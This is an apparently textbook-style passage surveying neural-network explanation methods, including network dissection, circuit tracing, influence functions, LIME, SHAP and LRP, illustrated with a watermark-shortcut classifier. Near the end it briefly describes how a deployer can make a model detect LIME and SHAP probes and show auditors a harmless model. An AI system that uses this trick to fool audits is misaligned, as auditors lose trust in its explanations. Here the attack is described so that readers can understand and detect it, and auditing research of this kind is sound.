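Activation maximisation also works for a single unit, if $f$ is the unit's activation instead of a class score, but a person then has to decide what the resulting image shows. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automates this step for convolutional networks by comparing each unit with a large set of labelled concepts.

Their dataset, Broden, contains images in which people or software have marked colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. Network dissection runs all the images through the network and records every unit's activation map. For each unit $k$, it finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed. It enlarges each map to the size of the image and keeps the area above the threshold as a mask $M_k(x)$. It then compares the masks with the areas $L_c(x)$ labelled as concept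 $c$, using intersection over union across the whole dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector of a concept if this score is above 0.04, and label it with its highest-scoring concept. This threshold is low, since masks and a concept of equal area would need to overlap by only about 8% of that area. But the masks cover so little of the images that high scores are often impossible. If a concept covers 5% of the area and the masks 0.5%, the score can't exceed 0.1 even if every mask lies inside the concept.

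People checked the labels by judging whether each one described the image patches that most activated its unit. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of units. They randomly rotated the representation in that last layer, which has 256 units, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the original units are easier to interpret than random mixtures. But the rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it and give exactly the same predictions. Two networks can therefore behave identically even if only one has a unit that detects watermarks,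 so a developer who finds no such unit can't conclude that the network ignores watermarks.

A network may instead represent a watermark as a direction across many units. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), the researchers planted a watermark that pushed a network's predictions towards the class "rook". Their method then learned six directions in the network's activations, one of which detected the watermark with an IoU of 0.85.

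Network dissection can only find concepts in its labelled set. To look for a suspected watermark, a developer can build a dedicated set. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) did this in *Mark My Words* for networks trained on ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photos. They took 998 images, added a random string of seven characters to a copy of each, and measured how well each unit's activation separated the copies from the originals. They repeated this with Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and with digits, in 20 networks.

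The classes that responded most to Latin text included "web site" and "book jacket", which makes sense, but those that responded to Chinese text included "carton", "monitor", "broom" and "apron", which have nothing to do with writing. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to Chinese text. A class score can rise without becoming the highest, so a Chinese watermark would not necessarily change the prediction to one of these classes. However, Bykov and colleagues cite another study in which transparent Chinese watermarks reduced the networks' performance by 10.6% on average.

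A unit that detects watermarks may have no effect on the output. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises this objection to network dissection and activation maximisation, and calls for experiments that remove the units. It also notes that only about a quarter of the concepts in the labelled set matched any unit.

In one experiment of this kind, Bykov and colleagues kept a trained DenseNet-161 fixed and trained a new final layer on a different set of photos, leaving out the units most sensitive to Chinese watermarks. Leaving out 0.5% of the units made the new classes much less sensitive to the watermarks, and leaving out up to 10% didn't significantly affect accuracy. These units evidently carried information about watermarks to the new classes. The experiment doesn't show how a unit in an earlier layer would affect the output, which is a question about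 mechanism.

### Circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce an output. In a small network, a circuit can be only one step long. In the two-map network used to illustrate CAM, the watermark map had an average activation of 1.5 and a "horse" weight of 1.5, so it contributed 2.25 of the total score of 2.75. In a deep network, a unit that detects lettering could affect the score through many layers. It might raise "horse" directly or suppress a feature that supports "cow".

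*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents a method for tracing such paths in language models. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately.

The method starts by training a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the MLPs. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives, so its features represent a step in the computation. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

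$$a^{\ell} = \sigma(W^{\ell}_{enc}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{dec}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the estimate of the MLP's output, and $\sigma$ sets values below a threshold to zero.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure.

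A model that differs from the original half the time can't explain a particular output, so the next step is to correct it for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues add the difference between each MLP's real output and its estimate, and they freeze the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The corrected model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Its features also now affect one another linearly, so the effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

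$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the activation of $s$ times the strength of its connection to $t$. This is the same arithmetic as in the horse example.

These effects are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. A person then labels the remaining features and groups similar ones.

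For the prompt "36+59=", the graph of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku showed separate, parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and another computed that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for the final 6. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, so only the final digit changed. Without an experiment like this, the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model.

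Some of the original model's computation stays hidden. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other features but have no inputs, so nobody can trace them back further. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a garbled request for malicious software, which it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

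Freezing attention hides how the model computes where to attend. In one multiple-choice question, the model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on the correct option, but didn't show why the model treated 1945 as correct. That step depended on where the model attended, which the method takes as given. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though suppressing a feature can decide an answer.

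The replacement model may also reach its output in a different way from the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged further with each layer. The graphs are therefore less reliable over long paths, such as one from an early lettering detector to a final "horse" score.

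*Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes an open software library for making such graphs. Its developers tested the library on language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each graph covers one prompt, so a mechanism found in it is a local explanation, like a heatmap, unless the same path appears in graphs for other prompts.

### Influence functions

Even a complete circuit would not show why the network learned to use watermarks. To explain that, the developer has to determine how the network would differ without a particular training image. The developer could retrain it without each image in turn, but 1.3 million images would require 1.3 million training runs.

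Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the answer without retraining. Let $\hat{\theta}$ be the trained weights and $L(z, \theta)$ the loss on example $z$. Training minimises the average loss over $n$ examples. If one example $z$ counts slightly more, by an amount $\epsilon$, the best weights move at the rate

$$\frac{d\hat{\theta}}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat{\theta}),$$

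where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The gradient gives the direction in which the example pulls the weights, and $H^{-1}$ accounts for how strongly the other examples resist. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the influence of $z$ on that test example:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{test}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{test}, \hat{\theta})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat{\theta}).$$

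Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in the test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$. A positive change means the example was helpful, because the model would do worse without it, and a negative change means it was harmful.

A model with a single weight shows the method and its error. Suppose the training values are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss is half the squared distance from the weight to each value. Training sets the weight to the average, 4. The gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the weight increases at a rate of 6 as that value gains importance. The method therefore estimates that removing the value would change the weight by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. Retraining without it would give 2, the average of the other three. The estimate is wrong because removing one of four values is not a small change, but with thousands of values the error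 would be negligible.

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining. For a convolutional network that classified handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes for the 100 most influential images had a correlation of 0.86. The network had only 2,616 parameters, so this result is weak evidence about large networks.

They also introduced a fault into a simpler model that predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. From the 24 children in the training data, they removed 20 who had not been readmitted, which left three who had been and one who had not. The model then misclassified many children in the test data. The cause was not clear from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the feature marking a patient as a child. However, the four children left in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence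 on the prediction for a misclassified child as the next most influential patients.

With the horse classifier, the developer could start from a watermarked cow photo that the network classifies as a horse. Horse photos with the same watermark should be among the most harmful training images for this photo. The developer still has to notice that they share the watermark, because each score applies to a whole image.

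*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) narrows this down by mapping which pixels of a training image affected the test prediction. In one experiment, the researchers put a coloured patch in the corner of some training photos of dogs and added the same patch to test photos of ships. As the share of dogs with the patch rose, accuracy on the patched ships fell and more of the highest-scoring training pixels lay inside the patch. The method thus identified both the training images that led the model to learn the shortcut and the part of those images responsible.

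### Newer data attribution

Influence functions assume that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss has a simple bowl shape. Deep networks meet neither condition. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report in *MAGIC* that earlier estimates for such networks correlate only moderately with the true values. Their method instead calculates the derivative through the training run.

It gives each training example a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if it is left out. The function $f(w)$ is the result of training with those weights and then measuring something about the model, such as its loss on one test photo. The effect of any change to the data is then approximately

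$$\hat{f}(w) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \nabla f(\mathbf{1})^\top (w - \mathbf{1}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ stands for the full training set. The gradient $\nabla f(\mathbf{1})$, called a metagradient, takes into account every step by which training changed the weights. One metagradient gives predictions for the removal of any group of examples, but only for the one measurement that $f$ represents.

Ilyas and Engstrom retrained an image classifier after removing random 1% subsets of its training data. Their predictions of the test loss had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual loss, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

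These figures concern a slightly different subject from that of earlier methods. The initial weights and the order of the data are usually random, so training on the same data can produce different models. Earlier methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random choices and predict how one specific model would have turned out. A developer with a faulty model wants this second kind of prediction, but it requires access to the whole training procedure. The procedure must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights given to the training examples have only small effects on the gradient, and many standard procedures have to be modified to meet this condition.

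The success with random subsets may not carry over to a watermark. Removing a random 1% of the data takes out some examples of every kind, whereas removing all watermarked horse photos would take away the entire reason for the shortcut. That change is larger and more one-sided, so the linear approximation could be much worse. For the same reason, Koh and Liang left the effect of whole subpopulations as an open question for their method.

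*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) points out that an influence score is defined for one test input. A training image that harms the prediction for one cow may help with another. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) collects the scores in an influence matrix, which records the effect of every training example on every test query. The developer could use such a matrix to check whether the watermarked horses harm predictions for watermarked photos in general or only for the cow photo that prompted the search.

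### From a few explanations to the whole model

One faithful explanation is enough to show that a network sometimes relies on a watermark, but not how often. A few heatmaps that don't show this reliance can't prove that it never happens. It's easy to overgeneralize because a paper or a debugging session usually shows a few clear examples, which people take as typical.

Hinns and Martens (2025) report in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that about 20% of the horse training images had a watermark in the photo collection where Lapuschkin and colleagues found the watermark problem. If a developer picks five of these horse images at random, the chance that none has a watermark is $0.8^5$, or 33%. The developer would need 14 images for a 95% chance of including at least one with a watermark, and 299 for a fault that affects 1% of images. These numbers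 are optimistic because, as Hinns and Martens note, an explanation doesn't always reveal a shortcut that the model is using.

A developer can also make the opposite mistake by looking only at misclassified photos. If most of them contain watermarks, the developer may conclude that the network has learned nothing about horses, even though it classifies clean photos correctly by the shape of the animal.

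Hinns and Martens combine many heatmaps in a table. A segmentation model divides each photo into named parts, such as "mane", "hooves" and "watermark". The method averages the heatmap's scores within each part, then averages the results for parts with the same name across all the photos. In a test with photos of horses and zebras, they put a watermark in a random corner of zebra images. The watermark got an average score of 0.0135, the mane 0.0051 and the hooves 0.0013.

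These scores are averaged over only the photos in which the part appears. Counting a missing part as zero instead can hide a rare fault. If the watermark were in a tenth of the photos and the hooves in all of them, the watermark's score would fall to 0.00135, about the same as the hooves' score. A developer needs both averages, because the first measures how much a part matters when it is present and the second also reflects how common it is. Neither shows whether the part counted for or against the class, because the method discards the sign.

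Researchers can also use the tables to compare models. Hinns and Martens trained one network on photos in which each action had a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall, and another on more varied photos. For all three actions they examined, the second network relied more on the person than the first did. It still relied heavily on the background, which a few well-chosen heatmaps could easily have hidden.

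Grouping by name works even if the watermark moves around, while clustering heatmaps by appearance would tend to give each position its own cluster. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024), an earlier paper by Hinns and Martens, counts how often changing a named part changes the predicted class. Each of the four corners had 22% to 30% of the cases involving a watermark.

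But names only help if a person or model can supply them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) instead divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and compares the average rankings of three models: the model under test, one trained on balanced data, and one that predicts a sensitive attribute of the people in the images. If the tested model's ranking resembles the attribute model's, it may be using the same regions as a shortcut, even if nobody can see what the regions contain. This probably works best when the images line up, as chest X-rays do, because each region then shows the same thing in every image.

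Combining explanations makes the sample larger but doesn't make each explanation more faithful. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would still miss black lettering, no matter how many photos the developer included.

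## How much access to the network does a method need?

*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) follows the usual division between model-agnostic methods, which can only query the model, and model-specific ones. Other papers use "model-agnostic" more loosely. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to gradient-based methods, which *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) classes as model-specific. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) even applies "model-agnostic" to a method that needs a record of every operation the network performs.

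A developer examining a model on someone else's server can't rely on such a label, because the server may return scores but no gradients. Five levels of access describe more exactly what a method requires.

| Level of access | What the method uses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The outputs for inputs the user chooses | Occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP |
| Gradients | The rate at which the output changes with each input value | Gradient saliency, integrated gradients |
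| Activations and weights | Values inside the network, and often the ability to change them | TCAV, network dissection, sparse autoencoders |
| Known layer types | A particular kind of layer, or a separate rule for each kind | Grad-CAM, LRP |
| One architecture | A fixed arrangement of layers, or code written for one family of models | CAM, the original AttnLRP software |

Each level normally includes the ones above it, since anyone who has the weights can also compute gradients and run queries. Access to training data is separate. Influence functions need this data, but a developer who downloads a finished network usually doesn't get it.

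Two methods that look alike can need different access. Meaningful Perturbation blurs parts of a photo and measures how far the score falls, much as occlusion does. But it uses gradients to search for the smallest blur that lowers the score, so it works only on differentiable models, as *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) points out.

A developer who can only query a network could still estimate a gradient by changing one input value at a time and recording the change in the score. For a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, this would take 150,528 extra queries, and the server would have to report its scores very precisely. But even with unlimited queries, the developer could not find out which neuron was active.

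### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to work with queries alone. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the input. For a photo, it describes each copy by a list $z'$ with one entry per superpixel, which is 1 if the superpixel is visible and 0 if it is greyed out. The explanation is the simple model $g$ that minimises

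$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2.$$

Here $f(z)$ is the network's output for an altered photo $z$, and $g(z')$ is the simple model's estimate of that output. The weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the altered photo and the original grows, so the fit matters most for photos close to the original. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight shrinks. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated models.

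In the usual version, $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ adds up the weights of the visible superpixels, and $\Omega$ limits the number of nonzero weights to $K$. The program greys out random sets of superpixels, runs the network on each altered photo and records the outputs. It then picks $K$ superpixels with a regression technique called the lasso, which sets weak weights to zero, and fits their weights by least squares. A large positive weight means the superpixel supports the class.

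The output $f(z)$ can be a probability, or 1 for "horse" and 0 for anything else. LIME can therefore work with a server that returns only labels, whereas ordinary occlusion usually cannot. LIME hides many superpixels at once, so some altered photos may lose the label "horse" even if hiding any single region would not change it.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a fault in a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of the test messages, but LIME gave high weights to words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The classifier was a support vector machine, an older kind of model with no layers, and LIME needed no changes to explain it.

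The units of explanation limit which faults LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". Hiding superpixels can't expose its rule, because every superpixel is sepia. The fit can also be poor if the network's behaviour is far from a simple sum even near the original photo, though the developer can detect this by checking how well $g$ reproduces the recorded outputs. Carrillo and colleagues warn that a second run can give a different explanation of the same prediction, because the altered copies are a random sample.

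### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

Occlusion fails when two features can substitute for each other, as with the watermark stamped in two corners of the horse photo. If the network outputs 1 when at least one watermark is visible and 0 otherwise, both corners get an occlusion score of 0.

The Shapley value avoids this by also measuring what each feature adds when others are missing. For feature $i$ in a set $F$ of features, it is

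$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

where $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are visible, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of revealing the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

With two watermarks, there are two possible sets $S$ for the first one. If $S$ is empty, revealing the first watermark raises the output from 0 to 1. If $S$ contains the second watermark, the output is already 1 and stays there. Both cases have a weight of 1/2, so

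$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

By symmetry, $\phi_2$ is also 1/2, and the scores add up to the whole output.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that Shapley values are the only explanations, among those that are sums of one score per feature, with all three of the following properties. The scores and a base value add up to the output. A missing feature scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its score does not fall.

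They also found a way to compute the values with LIME's machinery. Their method, Kernel SHAP, drops the penalty $\Omega$, adds a constant $\phi_0$ to the sum and replaces LIME's distance-based weight with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ the number that are visible. The weight is infinite when all or none are visible, which forces the fitted sum to match the network exactly in those two cases. In the watermark example, this makes $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$. What remains is to minimise $(1-\phi_1)^2 + (1-\phi_2)^2$, and the answer is again 1/2 for each.

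LIME gives a different result. If it weights the intact photo by 1 and a photo with one corner hidden by 1/2, the best fit gives each watermark a score of 0.6. The scores add up to 1.2, more than the output they are supposed to explain, and a different $\sigma$ would change them.

The Shapley value doesn't make occlusion redundant, though. It gives the same scores to networks that use the two watermarks in quite different ways.

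| How the network uses the watermarks | Occlusion scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough for an output of 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Both are needed for an output of 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Each adds 1/2 to the output | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

A developer can stop the network from using the watermarks by covering one corner if the network needs both watermarks, but has to cover both corners if either watermark is enough. Samek and colleagues describe an extension that scores pairs of features. The score for two features depends on $f(\{1,2\}) - f(\{1\}) - f(\{2\}) + f(\varnothing)$, which is −1, +1 and 0 in the three rows. They consider it infeasible to compute such scores exactly for most deep networks.

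*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that calculating single Shapley values exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast as the number of features grows. Kernel SHAP therefore runs the network on a sample of the possible sets of features.

Kernel SHAP also needs values to replace the hidden features. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses the average output over inputs that share the visible features, but Kernel SHAP usually assumes that features are independent and takes the replacements from other examples, regardless of the visible values. In a table of loan applicants, this could combine an age of 19 with 30 years of employment.

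SHAP methods differ in how much access to the model they need. Kernel SHAP only needs to query the model, but Lundberg and Lee also propose faster versions that use the model's structure. Linear SHAP computes the scores directly from the weights of a linear model, and Deep SHAP passes them back through the layers of a network. Tree SHAP, a later version, works only on models made of decision trees.

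### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs the activations, the weights and a rule for every type of layer. It passes the output score, which it calls relevance, back through the network one layer at a time. In the simplest rule, value $x_i$ in one layer receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad z_j = b_j + \sum_k x_k\, w_{kj},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $x_i$ to neuron $j$ in the layer above, $b_j$ is a constant and $R_j$ is that neuron's relevance. Each neuron passes its relevance down in proportion to what each input contributed to its sum. If the constants are zero, every layer has the same total relevance.

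Take a network with inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2) = 4, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2) = 1, \qquad f = h_1 + 2h_2 = 6.$$

The output's relevance of 6 splits into 4 for $h_1$ and 2 for $h_2$, which are their contributions to the sum. The two inputs each contributed 2 to $h_1$, so each receives half of $h_1$'s relevance, or 2. The input $x_1$ contributed 3 to $h_2$ and $x_2$ contributed −2, for a sum of 1, so $x_1$ receives $3/1 \times 2 = 6$ and $x_2$ receives $-2/1 \times 2 = -4$. The final scores are 8 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$, which add up to 6.

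The neuron $h_2$ had only 2 units of relevance but passed down 6 and −4, because its inputs nearly cancelled out. In a deep network, many such cancellations produce a noisy heatmap. Koenen and Wright note that in networks whose only nonlinear function is ReLU, the simplest rule gives the same scores as multiplying each input by its gradient, so it has the same noise as the gradient.

Other rules reduce the problem. The ε rule adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero. The γ rule favours positive contributions by replacing $w_{ij}$ with $w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+$, where $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$, the scores in the example become 5 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

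These scores are less extreme, but the one for $x_2$ has changed sign. Setting $x_2$ to zero would raise the output from 6 to 8, so $x_2$ does count against the output here, as the simplest rule indicated. Samek and colleagues found that heatmaps from LRP tended to contain fewer negative scores than those from integrated gradients. A developer looking for evidence against a class should therefore check which rule the software applies.

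How well LRP works also depends on the network's design. In the pixel-flipping test of Samek and colleagues, it was more faithful on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. VGG-16 shrinks its feature maps with pooling layers, which summarise small blocks of a map, whereas ResNet-50 mostly uses convolutions that skip positions. Samek and colleagues suggest that VGG-16's more explicit structure is better suited to redistributing relevance. This is plausible, but the networks also differ in depth and in their skip connections, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

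### Adapting LRP to transformers

Transformers contain operations that the older rules don't fit. In an attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers computed from its activations. The layer compares queries with keys to score every pair of tokens, turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the values:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV.$$

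The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a key, and softmax produces the attention weights. The simplest LRP rule assumes that the network multiplies activations by fixed weights. Attention multiplies activations by other activations, and the rule doesn't specify how to share relevance between them.

An early method, CP-LRP (2022), avoided the problem by treating the attention weights $A$ as fixed and sending all the relevance through the values $V$. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also left out the MLP blocks. The resulting scores could not show why the model attended to one token rather than another.

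Achtibat and colleagues derived new rules for these operations and called the result AttnLRP. When two activations are multiplied, each receives half of the relevance of the product. For softmax, an input $x_i$ with output $s_i$ receives

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big).$$

Suppose softmax turns the scores 2 and 0 into the weights 0.88 and 0.12, and the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second a relevance of 0. The first score receives $2 \times (1 - 0.88) = 0.24$ and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.76 goes to a hidden constant. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that part of softmax's output doesn't come from the scores, since softmax gives every token an equal, nonzero weight even when all the scores are zero.

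They report that AttnLRP is more faithful than its rivals on several language and vision models. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results for BERT, an older language model. It compares both versions of LRP with leave-one-out scores, which are occlusion scores for single words or word pieces. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. In a test that removed words in order of importance, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews and CP-LRP on the long ones.

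Leave-one-out is a questionable standard for this comparison. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either word is enough for the network to classify the review as negative, both get a leave-one-out score near zero, just as the two watermarks did. A method that gives both words high scores is more informative, but it would do worse in the comparison.

A further obstacle is that somebody has to adapt the LRP software to each model. LRP can run as a modified backward pass, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes a version that changes the gradient calculation slightly at certain layers and multiplies the result by the input. Lee and Millan Arias report that the AttnLRP library supports a short list of model families, including Llama, Qwen and BERT, and needs its own modified copy of the code for each.

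DynamicLRP assigns rules to elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. A new architecture usually combines the same operations in a new way, so it should need no new rules. The method follows the computation graph, which deep learning software records to calculate gradients. To divide the relevance of a sum $c = a + b$ between $a$ and $b$, the method needs their values, but the software doesn't store them because the gradient of a sum doesn't depend on them. DynamicLRP therefore postpones this step, continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$, and then divides the relevance.

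DynamicLRP has rules for 47 kinds of operation, which covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures, including a speech recogniser and Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. On VGG-16, it scored 1.77 in a faithfulness test, compared with 1.69 for a specialised LRP program. It can fairly be called architecture-agnostic, but a developer who can only query a model can't use it.

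### Hosted models and unnatural inputs

Query-only methods are often the only choice for a model on somebody else's server. They also make it easy to compare different kinds of models, because the developer can apply the same procedure to each.

Nourelahi and colleagues compared nine methods on 12 image classifiers with five architectures. They left CAM out of the overall ranking because some networks, such as AlexNet, lack the pooling layer it needs. Of the other eight methods, Grad-CAM and RISE were among the top three on all four measures. RISE only needs to query the network. It hides random parts of a photo many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high. Meaningful Perturbation ranked worst overall even though it uses gradients, so greater access did not guarantee better heatmaps.

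Two of the four measures score heatmaps by how well they match boxes drawn by people, so a heatmap that faithfully represents a faulty network can score poorly. The other two depend heavily on how confident a network's predictions are. The ranking is therefore better evidence of how well a method locates objects than of how well it reveals a network's faults.

Some of the networks had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Gradient-based heatmaps located objects significantly better for these networks than for ordinary ones, but CAM-based and perturbation-based methods showed no such difference. Comparing two networks by their gradient maps may therefore measure how smooth their gradients are as well as what the networks rely on.

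The main weakness of query-only methods is that they rely on inputs that would rarely or never occur in use, as already seen with occlusion's blank rectangles. Integrated gradients has the same problem, since it runs the network on faded versions of a photo, but methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP have no other source of information.

A dishonest owner can exploit this, as Slack and colleagues showed with LIME and SHAP in 2020. A lender, for example, could build a detector that sends real applications to a discriminatory model and the altered ones that LIME generates to a harmless model. The explanation would then accurately describe the harmless model, which never decides on a real loan. An auditor with access to the code could find the detector, and one limited to queries could still test for discrimination by submitting realistic applications that differ in only one respect.

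### Concepts without internal access

TCAV needs activations and gradients, but a developer can also relate concepts to predictions using queries alone. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, start from photos that people or captioning software have labelled with concepts. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the model assigns photo $x$ to the class and −1 if it doesn't, and let $c(x)$ be 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. They propose three averages:

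$$\mathbb{E}[h(x)\,c(x)], \qquad \mathbb{E}[c(x) \mid h(x) = 1], \qquad \mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = 1].$$

The average of $h(x)\,c(x)$ measures how often concept and prediction agree. The average of $c(x)$ over photos the model assigns to the class measures how necessary the concept is, and the average of $h(x)$ over photos that contain the concept measures how sufficient it is. All three averages require no access to the network beyond its predicted labels.

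Suppose the horse classifier labels 200 photos "horse", and 40 of these have a watermark. The necessity score is $(40 - 160)/200 = -0.6$, so the watermark is not necessary for that label. If the collection contains 50 watermarked photos in all, the sufficiency score is $(40 - 10)/50 = 0.6$, so the classifier usually labels watermarked photos "horse".

These figures show which concepts and predictions occur together. No step changes the concept to see whether the prediction changes, so the figures don't show that the network uses the watermark. If the photographer mostly took pictures of horses, a network that recognised the animals and ignored the lettering would get the same scores. A developer can avoid this problem by first pasting the watermark onto randomly chosen photos, so that it is no longer correlated with horses.

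Feng and colleagues argue that TCAV also measures necessity. Their proof covers a version of TCAV that averages the derivatives instead of counting the positive ones, applied to the last layer. It also assumes that the model assigns a photo to the class only when the photo's activations point in almost exactly the direction associated with the class. Few real classifiers are likely to meet this condition. For ordinary networks, the two methods can disagree, because TCAV measures how the score changes with a small step towards the concept.

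The query-only measures have the advantage of applying to any classifier. Feng and colleagues used them to compare a logistic regression with a random forest, which share no layers or activations.

### Should identical networks get identical explanations?

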